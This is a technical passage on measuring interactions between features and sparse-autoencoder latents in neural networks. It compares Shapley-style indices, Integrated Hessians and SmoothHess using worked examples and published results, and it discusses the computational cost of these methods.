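Suppose each of the other latents is present with probability x, independently of the rest. The average second difference for i and j is then

D(x) = Σ a(T) xᵗ⁻²

where the sum runs over every set T that contains both i and j, and t is the size of T. Each dividend contributes only if the other t − 2 members of its set are present, which has probability xᵗ⁻².

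Every index above can be computed from this curve. Grabisch and colleagues show that D(0) is the pair's dividend, D(1/2) is its Banzhaf index, and the unweighted average of D from 0 to 1 is its Shapley interaction index. The Shapley-Taylor index is an average of D with weight 2(1 − x), which emphasises low values of x, and Faith-Shap uses the weight 6x(1 − x), which emphasises the middle. In the three-latent example D(x) = x, so these averages are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, as before. All the indices therefore agree when no dividend involves more than two latents, apart from the Fourier coefficient's change of scale. They differ only in how much of each larger dividend they assign to its pairs.

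The curve can also help compute Shapley interaction scores. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a compact model to a network's outputs on graphs such as molecules, with the graph's nodes as players. It then computes these scores by evaluating the fitted model at a few values of x.

A single average can hide a change of sign along the curve. For example, suppose an output is 1 when at least two of the latents A, B and C are present, and 0 otherwise. A and B behave as an AND when C is absent, with a second difference of +1, and as an OR when C is present, with a second difference of −1. If each latent is kept with probability x, the average second difference is D(x) = 1 − 2x, which is +0.8 at x = 0.1 and −0.8 at x = 0.9. The Shapley interaction, Faith-Shap and Banzhaf scores for A and B are all 0.

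Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this zero a flaw in the Shapley interaction index, since a majority vote seems to depend entirely on interaction. Their own index gives each pair 1/3, so the three scores add up to the output of 1. But neither 1/3 nor 0 shows the change of sign.

### What the axioms guarantee

An axiom is a condition that an index must meet for every possible value function. All the indices here are linear, which means that if one output is the sum or difference of two others, its scores are the sum or difference of their scores. A pair's score for the logit difference between "are" and "is" is therefore its score for the "are" logit minus its score for the "is" logit. An experimenter can also average over prompts before or after scoring and get the same result, provided the players are the same for every prompt.

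The dummy axiom, in the form that Dhamdhere and colleagues use, requires a score of 0 for any pair containing a latent that changes the output by the same amount in every context. Symmetry requires equal scores for latents that play interchangeable roles. Many indices satisfy these three axioms, so each of the named indices needs at least one more axiom to define it uniquely.

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) adds a recursive axiom that ties pair scores to single scores. The axiom makes the Shapley interaction index of A and B equal to A's Shapley value when B is always present minus A's Shapley value when B is always absent. In the three-latent example, fixing B as present leaves an AND of A and C, so A's value is 1/2. Fixing B as absent makes A's value 0, so the index is 1/2. The index is therefore useful for measuring how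 much one latent's importance depends on another.

The efficiency axiom requires the scores of singles and pairs to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output with all the players and with none. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap satisfy it. The Shapley interaction index does not, because the pair scores for an AND of t latents add up to t/2. Without efficiency, a pair's score cannot be read as its share of the output.

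Efficiency does not determine how to divide interactions of three or more latents between single and pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues settle this with the interaction distribution axiom, which keeps such interactions out of the single scores. Their example is the output x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃. Shapley-Taylor gives each single a score of 1 and each pair c/3, so the scores add up to 3 + c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. Its scores also add up to 3 + c if each latent's single score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, which is 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but the scores would not then add up to 3 + c.) Faith-Shap also gives each single 1 − c/6. If c is 12, these last two methods give each latent a single score of −1, although each latent alone raises the output by 1.

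Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor's scores for single latents ignore any effect a latent has in combination with others. In their 11-person example, a person working alone achieves nothing and so scores 0, although people in larger groups usually contribute. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95, close to the one unit that a person adds apart from the pairwise penalties. Tsai and colleagues consider the interaction distribution axiom less natural than the others, but Faith-Shap needs its own extra condition, that the scores solve a weighted regression.

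The Banzhaf index meets a different requirement, about merging latents. If two latents always switch on and off together and the experimenter treats them as one, the merged latent's interaction with a third latent is the sum of the two original interactions. For example, when an output needs four latents, each pair has a Banzhaf score of 1/4. After two of them are merged, the output needs three, and the merged latent scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 with each of the others. The Shapley interaction score is 1/3 before merging and 1/2 after, whereas the sum would be 2/3. The Banzhaf index's additivity is useful for comparing dictionaries of different sizes, since one dictionary may use two latents where another uses one.

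### Matching the index to the question

An experimenter who wants to predict unmeasured coalitions from measured ones should use scores from a regression. If all coalitions are weighted equally, the best fit with singles and pairs is what Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. Its pair scores are Banzhaf indices, but its single scores and constant differ from those in the table because the regression fits all the terms together. For the three-latent AND, the constant is 1/8, each single scores −1/4 and each pair scores 1/2. The resulting predictions are off by 1/8 for each of the eight coalitions. Faith-Shap is exact for the empty and full coalitions and off by 1/6 for the other six. Shapley-Taylor is exact for all coalitions except those with two latents, where it predicts 1/3 instead of 0. The total squared errors of the three methods are 1/8, 1/6 and 1/3, respectively.

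The best fit depends on how much weight each coalition gets, so no single fit suits every purpose. If an application removes only a few latents at a time, the regression should give more weight to coalitions that keep most of them. Marichal and Mathonet solve the weighted regression for any set of independent inclusion probabilities.

To divide an output among latents and pairs, an experimenter needs an efficient index. With Shapley-Taylor, the experimenter can measure each single score directly, as the effect of adding that latent to the empty state. Faith-Shap's single scores have no such direct meaning, but together with its pair scores they describe intermediate coalitions better. If the largest interactions involve many latents, neither index describes them well using pairs.

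To detect whether two latents interact at all, average the squared second difference, because signed second differences can cancel to zero. In the majority vote, this average is 1 for A and B, while three of the indices give 0. It cannot distinguish a direct interaction from one that depends on other latents, which requires the dividends or the second differences in several contexts.

All these definitions assume that the experimenter can measure every coalition in the formula. For most of the indices, an exact score for one pair among 16 latents takes 65,536 runs, whereas the pair's dividend takes only four. The usual ways to reduce the number of runs are sampling and methods that exploit sparse interactions.

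### Scores for pairs of words and sounds

Researchers have tested these indices mainly on inputs, where they can compare the scores with known relations between words. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed Shapley-Taylor scores on 100 film reviews for a convolutional network that classifies sentiment. They used Integrated Gradients to choose a few influential words, then applied the exact formula to those. As fractions of the total change in output, the scores included 0.778 for the negation in "won't be disappointed" and 0.1 for "both" strengthening "inspiring". For a model that answers questions about a passage, the strongest pairs linked words in the question to matching words in the passage, such as "percentage" and "percent".

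Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews. They sampled 4,000 subsets of words per review. "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818 because "never forgot this movie" is praise. In another review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair scored −0.375. In both cases, the single-word scores alone would suggest the wrong sentiment.

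Such examples show that the scores can identify meaningful pairs, but not how reliably. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence from GPT-2, BERT and a speech-recognition model in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. For the two text models, they used Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens. Since a language model has one output per vocabulary item, they computed a Shapley-Taylor interaction for each output, took the length of the resulting vector and divided it by the length of the vector for the complete input. They estimated the scores by sampling random orders.

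This version of the index is always positive, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy, and the scores no longer add up to the output. Singhvi and colleagues also converted the models' logits to probabilities to make sentences comparable. As with log-probabilities, this can create interactions between effects that are additive in the logits.

Average scores were roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 and 0.2 to 0.3 in BERT. Scores fell steadily with the distance between the two tokens and with the pair's distance from the token the model was predicting, so all the later comparisons on text matched pairs on both distances.

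The evidence on grammar is much weaker. The study measured how many steps separate two words in a sentence's grammatical tree and correlated this number with the pair's score. In GPT-2, all the statistically significant correlations were between −0.05 and −0.09, so grammatically closer words interacted slightly more. The paper calls this relationship strong, but a rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the ranks. In BERT, the significant correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.04.

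*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, reported the opposite contrast, with a stronger link to grammar in BERT than in GPT-2. It cut sentences at 50 tokens instead of 20, but it is not clear that this caused the reversal. The correlations are so small that the difference between the two models is not a secure finding.

Idioms gave a more convincing result. The 2025 study used an automatic tagger to find idioms such as "close call", whose words change meaning together, and common phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their meanings. In both models, pairs within either kind of expression interacted more than average pairs at the same distances, and pairs within idioms interacted most. The words in both kinds often occur together, so co-occurrence alone is unlikely to explain why idioms scored higher.

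For speech, Singhvi and colleagues used 198 English recordings, about 20 minutes in total, and removed stretches of sound by replacing them with silence. They scored pairs of neighbouring stretches around the boundaries between speech sounds. Interactions were stronger where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. This fits the phonetic finding that a vowel's sound depends heavily on the consonants around it. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as "w" and "y", also interacted more with their neighbours than consonants such as "p" and "t", with some exceptions. Average scores for individual consonants were all small, from about 0.03 to 0.04.

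Singhvi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and note that their models were far smaller than those in commercial use. They did not measure interactions between features inside the models; the crosscoder study later did so with the same index. Scores for words can be checked against grammatical trees and lists of idioms, which give independent evidence about which words belong together, but no comparable record exists for latents.

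## Scoring pairs with second derivatives

Latents take continuous values, so an experimenter can use derivatives to look for interactions instead of switching latents on and off. The simplest score for two latents is their entry in the Hessian, the mixed second derivative of the output at the actual input. A derivative at a single point can be a poor guide to the effect of removing latents entirely. Averaging second derivatives over many points helps, but the result depends on which points are used.

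### The Hessian at a single point

Janizek and colleagues show that the plain Hessian can miss an interaction. Their example is a network that computes exclusive-or, where each feature cancels the other's effect. The network is saturated, or flat, at all four combinations of feature values, so every second derivative there is zero.

Near saturation, the score can even have the wrong sign. Consider a smooth version of AND,

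F(A, B) = σ(10(A + B − 1.5))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises gradually from 0 to 1. The output is 0.00 with neither latent, 0.01 with either one alone and 0.99 with both, so the second difference is +0.98. The mixed second derivative with both latents present is −0.66. At that point the output has almost reached its ceiling, and the little slope that remains in A shrinks as B increases. The latents look redundant, although neither does much without the other.

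*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem in image classifiers by using the Hessian only to find groups of interacting pixels, then scoring those groups with first derivatives integrated along a path. This prevents saturation from distorting the final scores, but it cannot recover a pair that the Hessian missed. The method keeps pairs whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, so any positive threshold would discard both the exclusive-or pair and the smooth AND.

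### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Hessians averages second derivatives along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Feature i's Integrated Gradients score is xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the average derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ along this line. Because this score is itself a function of the input, Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it again to measure how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i.

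The derivation starts by differentiating IGᵢ with respect to another feature xⱼ. This brings in a factor of α, because a change in xⱼ moves the point at position α on the path by only α times as much. The next step is to move the input itself from x′ towards x. When it has covered a fraction β of the way, the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and the point on the path becomes x′ + αβ(x − x′). Multiplying by xⱼ − x′ⱼ and integrating over β gives

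Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

When i and j are the same feature, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also depends on the variable of differentiation. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ therefore has an additional first-order term:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ

Only the product t = αβ affects where the formula evaluates the derivatives. The double integral for a pair therefore equals a single integral along the line from the baseline to the input, with weight t ln(1/t). This weight is zero at both ends and greatest about 37% of the way along. Saturation at the input no longer hides an interaction, provided the output curves somewhere along the line.

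The scores form a table with one row and one column per feature. Each row adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score. The whole table adds up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness. The table is symmetric (Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ), so the total score for a pair of different features is 2Γᵢⱼ. Janizek and colleagues interpret each diagonal entry as that feature's main effect, which is what remains of its Integrated Gradients score after subtracting its interactions with all other features.

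For the exclusive-or network with both features on, the diagonal entries are +5.48 and the other two are −5.48. Each row adds up to 0, so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0. It gives the same scores when both features are off, but the table distinguishes the two cases because all its entries are then 0.

In practice, a sum over points replaces the integrals. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points for the scores to add up approximately, and about 50 were often enough, although larger models generally needed more. When there is no single natural baseline, they average the scores over baselines drawn from the training data and call this version Expected Hessians.

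The method also requires a choice of path, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the model. With a zero baseline, the straight line scales all latents down together. Most of the weight then falls on activations in which every latent has only part of its usual value, which the model may never produce on real text.

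*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) describes the same construction more compactly. It writes Aᵢ for the operation that turns a function into its Integrated Gradients score for feature i, so the pair score is AᵢAⱼF. If F is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then AᵢAⱼF is zero for every pair of different features, and AᵢAᵢF is the whole effect of feature i. Applying three operations gives scores for triples.

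To test this, Butler and colleagues generated 500 noisy samples from the formula

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

and fitted a smooth statistical model to them. The second-order scores recovered which features interact, and the third-order scores recovered the two triples. The formula consists entirely of products and single terms, so this is an easy case for a method based on derivatives.

### How the scores divide a product

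The simplest interaction is F = xy with a baseline of zero. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and the average of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both xy/4. The second derivative with respect to x alone is zero, so Γ₁₁ comes entirely from the first-order term. The slope in x at the point (αβx, αβy) is αβy, which averages to y/4, and multiplying by x gives Γ₁₁ = xy/4. Γ₂₂ is also xy/4 by symmetry. The pair therefore receives xy/2 in total, and the other half counts as main effects.

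When the output is xy, neither feature has any effect alone, since the output is zero whenever x or y is zero. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair xy − 0 − 0 + 0 = xy, the whole output. Integrated Hessians instead divides the first-order scores from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients assigns xy/2 to x, and Integrated Hessians attributes half of that score to x and half to y. This division is correct, but the diagonal entry for x, which is the half attributed to x itself, is not the effect of x acting alone.

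Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) make this criticism precise in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They define a pure interaction of a set of features as a function that depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. Their baseline test applies to methods that score sets of up to k features. To pass, a method must assign a pure interaction of k or fewer features entirely to the set of those features. Integrated Hessians fails this test on the function xy.

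Every function of continuous features provably splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. This split extends the Harsanyi dividend, which is defined for players that are either present or absent, to functions of continuous inputs.

For a product of powers xᵃyᵇ, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Hessians gives the pair a share of 2ab/(a + b)², while x and y get a²/(a + b)² and b²/(a + b)² as main effects. In one of their examples, x¹⁰⁰y, the pair receives only 2% of the output and x receives 98% as a main effect, although x has no effect when y is zero. They consider the Integrated Gradients scores for this function, 100/101 for x and 1/101 for y, fairer than the Shapley value's equal split. Weighting by exponent is reasonable for dividing credit between x and y, but it makes the second-order scores misleading about how much of the output depends on both.

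Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two fixes. Augmented Integrated Hessians measures the pure effects of single features and pairs directly, then applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains. Sum of Powers also gives single features and pairs their pure effects, but it assigns interactions among three or more features only to pairs. When features appear with different powers, it gives more to pairs whose features have higher powers. For x²yz, it gives 3/8 to each pair containing x and 1/4 to the pair of y and z, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The table shows the shares of xy and xyz that each method assigns, counting both entries for a pair.

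| Method | xy: each single | xy: the pair | xyz: each single | xyz: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0 | 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Moving to third order does not solve the problem either. Applying Integrated Gradients three times to xyz, as Butler and colleagues propose, assigns only 2/9 of the output to the triple and the rest to pairs and single variables.

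For latents, the repairs have the same drawback as the Harsanyi dividend. They measure each pair with all other latents at baseline, which is the least natural context. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose.

### Half the weight of a Taylor expansion

The same factor of a half appears when Integrated Hessians is compared with a Taylor expansion. Suppose F is quadratic, with gradient g at the baseline and Hessian H, and write dᵢ for xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Then

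F(x) − F(x′) = Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

where the second sum runs over all i and j. Each pair appears in it twice, once as ij and once as ji, so its total contribution is Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ. This is also the pair's second difference. Integrated Hessians multiplies each second-derivative term by 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the pair receives half as much.

The scores still add up to the full change in output because the first-order term on the diagonal contains the other half of the curvature's contribution. That term averages the gradient along the path, and curvature changes the gradient along the way. For feature i, the term equals gᵢdᵢ plus a quarter of Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ.

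The missing half matters when someone uses only the second-derivative part. Zhang and Wang tested both this part and the full Taylor term as corrections to attribution patching, and the Taylor term was more accurate on all nine tasks. (Their paper also mentions an integral of 1/3 for the weight, but the double integral of αβ is 1/4.) They note that Integrated Hessians was designed to describe interactions, not to correct patching estimates.

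For a quadratic output, multiplying Γᵢⱼ by 4 recovers the second difference. No fixed factor works for other functions. In the smooth AND, Γᵢⱼ is 0.17, so multiplying by 4 would give about 0.70, but the second difference is 0.98.

### From the activation to its latents

Language-model software computes derivatives with respect to an activation, while the experimenter wants them with respect to latents. With the subtraction rule, the activation is x = Σ zᵢvᵢ plus parts that stay fixed, where zᵢ is the value of latent i and vᵢ is its direction. Increasing zᵢ by a small amount moves the activation by that amount along vᵢ. The chain rule then gives

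∂F/∂zᵢ = vᵢᵀ∇F

∂²F/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = vᵢᵀHvⱼ

where ∇F and H are the gradient and Hessian of the output with respect to the activation. In general, the chain rule for second derivatives has another term, for any curvature in how x depends on the latent values. Here that term is zero because the decoder is linear.

The score vᵢᵀHvⱼ depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a latent's direction vector and halving its value leaves the activation unchanged but doubles the score. Multiplying the score by both latents' values gives zᵢzⱼvᵢᵀHvⱼ, which does not depend on the scale and has the same units as the output.

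A single layer of neurons shows where the interaction comes from. Let neuron k compute g(pₖ), with input pₖ = wₖᵀx + bₖ, and let the output be the sum of these values with weights uₖ. Then

vᵢᵀHvⱼ = Σ uₖ g″(pₖ) (wₖᵀvᵢ)(wₖᵀvⱼ)

A neuron contributes to the interaction between two latents only if both latents change its input and its activation function g is curved at that input. Two latents can therefore interact even if their directions are perpendicular, provided both change the same neuron's input. They may also fail to interact when their directions are similar, because the relevant neurons may be in a linear range or their contributions may cancel.

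In a deep network, H includes all the layers after the edit, and the curvature of the nearest activation function predicts it poorly. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final output with respect to that neuron's input. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 across three model families, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting patching estimates with the activation function's curvature made them far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

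If an experimenter edits crosscoder latents at several layers, the second derivative becomes a sum over every pair of edited layers, where each term uses the latents' directions at those layers. For SAE latents edited at several token positions, the sum is over pairs of positions instead.

Methods that use a Hessian do not necessarily measure interactions between features. If two edits change the activation by δᵢ and δⱼ, the quadratic part of their joint effect is

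½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + ½ δⱼᵀHδⱼ + δᵢᵀHδⱼ

Only the last term is an interaction. The other two arise because the output is nonlinear in each latent separately. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses curvature to score the words in a language model's input, but its derivation of additive scores assumes that the terms linking different words are negligible, and those are the terms needed to score pairs.

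Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 SAE latents in each of two GPT-2 layers, one at a time, and found that adding the curvature term to the gradient estimates reduced their average error by more than 80%. The errors were already small, since the uncorrected estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. The Hessian therefore describes the effects of single latents well on this task, but the experiment did not test its terms for pairs.

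### Averaging curvature between the four states

The relation that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for patched components connects vᵢᵀHvⱼ to the second difference. Let x₀ be the activation with latents i and j both removed and all others in a fixed state. Restoring a fraction s of latent i and a fraction t of latent j gives the activation

x₀ + s zᵢvᵢ + t zⱼvⱼ

As s and t range from 0 to 1, these activations fill a parallelogram. Its corners are the four states in the second difference. Differentiating the output once with respect to s and once with respect to t gives zᵢzⱼvᵢᵀHvⱼ, with H evaluated at the corresponding point. Integrating over s gives the effect of restoring latent i, and integrating over t gives how much that effect changes when latent j is restored. Therefore

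Δᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼ × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ vᵢᵀH(x₀ + s zᵢvᵢ + t zⱼvⱼ)vⱼ ds dt

The four corner outputs therefore determine the average curvature over the parallelogram without any derivatives.

Integrated Hessians averages over different points. If i and j are the only players and their baseline is zero, its path is the diagonal of the parallelogram from "neither" to "both". With more players, the path leaves the parallelogram because the other latents change at the same time. Its scores therefore combine many contexts, whereas a second difference is computed in a single context. The table applies these measures to the smooth AND, with both latent values equal to 1.

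| Measure | Score for the pair |
|---|---|
| Second derivative with both latents present | −0.66 |
| Second derivative halfway, at A = B = 0.5 | +0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians, both entries added | +0.35 |
| Average over the parallelogram | +0.98 |

Integrated Hessians also gives each latent a main effect of 0.32, although either one alone raises the output by less than 0.01.

If an experimenter can evaluate the Hessian only once, the centre of the parallelogram is a better choice than a corner. The centre gives the exact second difference for any polynomial output of degree three or less, while a corner is guaranteed to do so only up to degree two. The table shows that the centre can still be very inaccurate when the output changes abruptly.

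The choice matters more when the Hessian changes quickly between the four states. Zhang and Wang estimated this rate of change for patches of attention heads. In GPT-2, the median rate fell steadily with depth, from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, so a single evaluation is riskier in its early layers. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. Longer edits also add risk because they can cross a region of strong curvature even if the Hessian changes slowly at most points.

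### Networks with ReLU neurons

ReLU neurons have no curvature away from their kinks, so both the plain Hessian and Integrated Hessians would give every pair a score of zero in a network built only from linear layers and ReLUs. In a transformer with ReLU neurons, attention and normalization have curvature, so the Hessian is not zero, but it still leaves out the interactions that arise at the kinks.

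Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU after training with SoftPlus,

SoftPlus(u) = (1/β) log(1 + eᵝᵘ)

which rounds off the kink. A larger β gives a closer match to ReLU. They cite a proof that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and first-order scores. The network needs no retraining.

The Hessian at a single point depends strongly on β. For the AND neuron ReLU(A + B − 1) with both latents present, the second difference is 1, but after the replacement the mixed second derivative is 0.20 for β = 1 and 0.0005 for β = 10. Integrated Hessians is more stable because its path crosses the kink for any β. As β grows, the pair's total score approaches 0.35. A large β confines the curvature to a small part of the path, so the calculation needs more points. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points that grows with the square of β.

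The drawback of a small β is that it changes the function. The second difference of the smoothed AND neuron is 0.86 for β = 10 but only 0.24 for β = 1. An experimenter can check for this change by comparing a few second differences before and after smoothing.

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2023) smooths the network's output instead of its neurons. It adds random Gaussian noise δ to the point x₀, averages the output over the noise, and takes the Hessian of that average. The averaging has to come first because the Hessians of the original ReLU network are all zero, so their average would be zero too, whereas the averaged output is a smooth function with curvature.

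Their method estimates this curvature from gradients alone. Extending a statistical result known as Stein's lemma, they prove that

Hessian of the averaged output = average of Σ⁻¹ δ (∇F(x₀ + δ))ᵀ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The experimenter draws many noise vectors, computes the gradient at each noisy point, multiplies each noise vector by its gradient to form a matrix, and averages the results. A final step makes the matrix symmetric. The idea is that if noise that raises feature i also tends to raise the slope in feature j, the two features interact. Near a kink, the slope jumps when the noise carries the input across it, and the average picks up that jump.

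The amount of noise plays the same role as β. For the AND neuron with both latents present, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each latent gives a score of 0.21. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no samples reach the kink, so the score is practically zero. Torop and colleagues suggest choosing the noise so that most samples fall at a chosen distance from the point, which works well when there are many features.

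SmoothHess can smooth more evenly than SoftPlus. One test used a ReLU network trained on the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. The average mixed derivative around the origin is (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5, and SmoothHess returned about this value except when the noise was very small. The SoftPlus estimate differed from 2.5 for nearly every β, because rounding each neuron separately does not weight all sides of the point equally. The test favours SmoothHess, since 2.5 is the right answer only if the goal is symmetric averaging.

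Gaussian noise can also push latent values below zero, which an encoder never does, and it activates latents that were absent. An experimenter studying the effect of removing two latents would learn more from points in the parallelogram whose corners are the four states (both latents present, either one removed, or both removed) than from noisy samples around one of those states.

Many current language models need neither remedy because their activation functions are smooth. Of the models that Zhang and Wang studied, GPT-2 and Pythia use GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 use gated neurons, which multiply a smooth function of one input by a second input. If one latent changes only the first input and another changes only the second, the neuron's output behaves much like the product xy, so the mixed second derivative is generally nonzero. Smoothness guarantees that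 the derivatives exist, but derivatives at one point may still misrepresent the effect of the whole edit, as the smooth AND shows.

### When the dictionary's own threshold matters

SAEs also have sharp thresholds. Many use a ReLU or a similar function that sets small values to zero, and a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values. Zhang and Wang mention these encoder functions as another source of curvature and leave measuring its size to future work.

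Whether the encoder's threshold affects the derivatives depends on where the experimenter makes the change. In the formula vᵢᵀHvⱼ, the experimenter varies the contributions zᵢvᵢ after the encoder has run, so the threshold has no effect, as with gradients under the subtraction rule. Smoothing the dictionary would not help here.

The threshold matters when the calculation passes through an encoder. This happens if an experimenter changes an earlier activation and lets the SAE recompute its latents, or reads a later latent's value as the output. Derivatives then miss any change that switches a latent on or off.

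TopK adds competition between latents. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have values of 2.0 and 1.9 before selection. The SAE keeps the first and drops the second. Raising the second by 0.2 makes the SAE drop the first instead. The first derivative of the dropped latent is zero until the switch, and the second derivatives don't predict it. An actual edit would reveal the effect, but the interaction would come from the dictionary's selection rule, not the language model.

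### Benchmarks on input features

Integrated Hessians and SmoothHess were developed for input features and first tested before researchers began scoring pairs of latents. In the 2021 journal version of the Integrated Hessians paper, Janizek and colleagues used simulated data with known interactions. The label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, drawn from the 45 possible pairs of ten random features. They trained a network on the data, removed interactions in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network, and measured how quickly its error grew.

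They repeated this for products, minimums, maximums and two functions of the pair's sum. Integrated Hessians outperformed all the heuristic methods, including the plain Hessian, on every type of interaction, and performed about as well as the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. The benchmark tests only the ranking of pairs, so giving every product half its true score would not affect the result. The data also contained no interactions among three or more features.

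Examples from film reviews show how to interpret the sign of an interaction in text. A language model that correctly judged "this movie was not bad" as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A weaker network that misjudged the sentence had mostly negative interactions. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives interacted positively with one another. Each adjective lowers the predicted sentiment, so the positive sign here indicates redundancy.

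Torop and colleagues tested whether a gradient and Hessian together could predict a classifier's output near a given image. Their method, SmoothHess, had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of three image datasets, two kinds of output and three distances. For the class score on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its mean squared error at the shortest distance was 0.001, compared with 0.002 for SoftPlus and 0.013 for a smoothed gradient without a Hessian. They tried over 100 values of β for SoftPlus and only three noise levels for SmoothHess, so better tuning does not explain the advantage.

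This is good evidence that second derivatives improve local predictions, but less direct evidence about pair scores, because the predictions also use the diagonal of the Hessian, which describes how the output responds to each feature by itself. The largest distance was 1.0, measured across all the pixels of an image, so the test does not show how well the method predicts the removal of whole features.

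Mehrotra and colleagues later found that SoftPlus gave noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers. They replaced it with another approximation, which spreads each neuron's curvature around its kink according to τ/(u² + τ)^(3/2), where u is the neuron's input and τ sets the width. They report sparser and more faithful explanations than earlier interaction methods on two sets of photographs. Their method also uses an image-segmentation model to group neighbouring pixels, so the improvement cannot be credited to the Hessian alone.

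## Keeping the number of model runs affordable

The number of model runs needed to score pairs depends on how many pairs there are and how many contexts each is measured in. A single second difference takes four runs, but pairs can share runs. With every other player present, scoring all pairs among n players takes one run that removes nothing, n runs that remove one player each, and n(n − 1)/2 runs that remove two. An exact average over contexts, such as the Banzhaf index, takes a run for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

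| Players | Pairs | Runs to score every pair in the full context | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 latents | 120 | 137 | 65,536 |
| 100 active latents on one token | 4,950 | 5,051 | about 10³⁰ |
| A dictionary of 16,384 latents | 134,209,536 | 134,225,921 | about 10⁴⁹³² |

At 100 runs a second, testing all the coalitions of 16 latents takes 11 minutes. Scoring every pair in the dictionary takes more than two weeks for one token of one prompt in one context. These sizes are realistic. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer for a Gemma model and 32,000 for GPT-2 and Llama. In the Gemma SAEs, an average of 59 to 141 latents are active at once, depending on the layer.

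### Leaving out inactive latents

With a zero baseline, inactive latents have no interactions, so leaving them out cuts the number of pairs from 134 million to about 5,000 without losing accuracy. This shortcut does not work with a mean or counterfactual baseline, which can change inactive latents too.

Keeping only the top 16 of 100 active latents is an approximation that drops 4,830 of the 4,950 pairs. It assumes that the pairs that matter are among the strongest latents. The remaining scores also describe only contexts in which the other 84 latents are present.

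### Fitting a regression to sampled coalitions

To average over contexts without running every coalition, an experimenter can sample some of them and fit a formula to the outputs. The procedure keeps each latent with probability 1/2, runs the model on the resulting coalition S, repeats this many times, and then uses least squares to fit

v(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

where the sums run over the latents and pairs in S. The coefficient θᵢⱼ estimates the pair's Banzhaf index. Every run contributes to every pair's score, because a random coalition is equally likely to contain both members of a pair, only the first, only the second, or neither.

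For 16 latents the formula has 137 coefficients, so the fit needs at least 137 coalitions. Ma and colleagues fitted it to 256 coalitions and tested it on another 128. The separate test matters because a formula with 137 coefficients can reproduce 137 outputs perfectly even if it can't predict the output for any other coalition.

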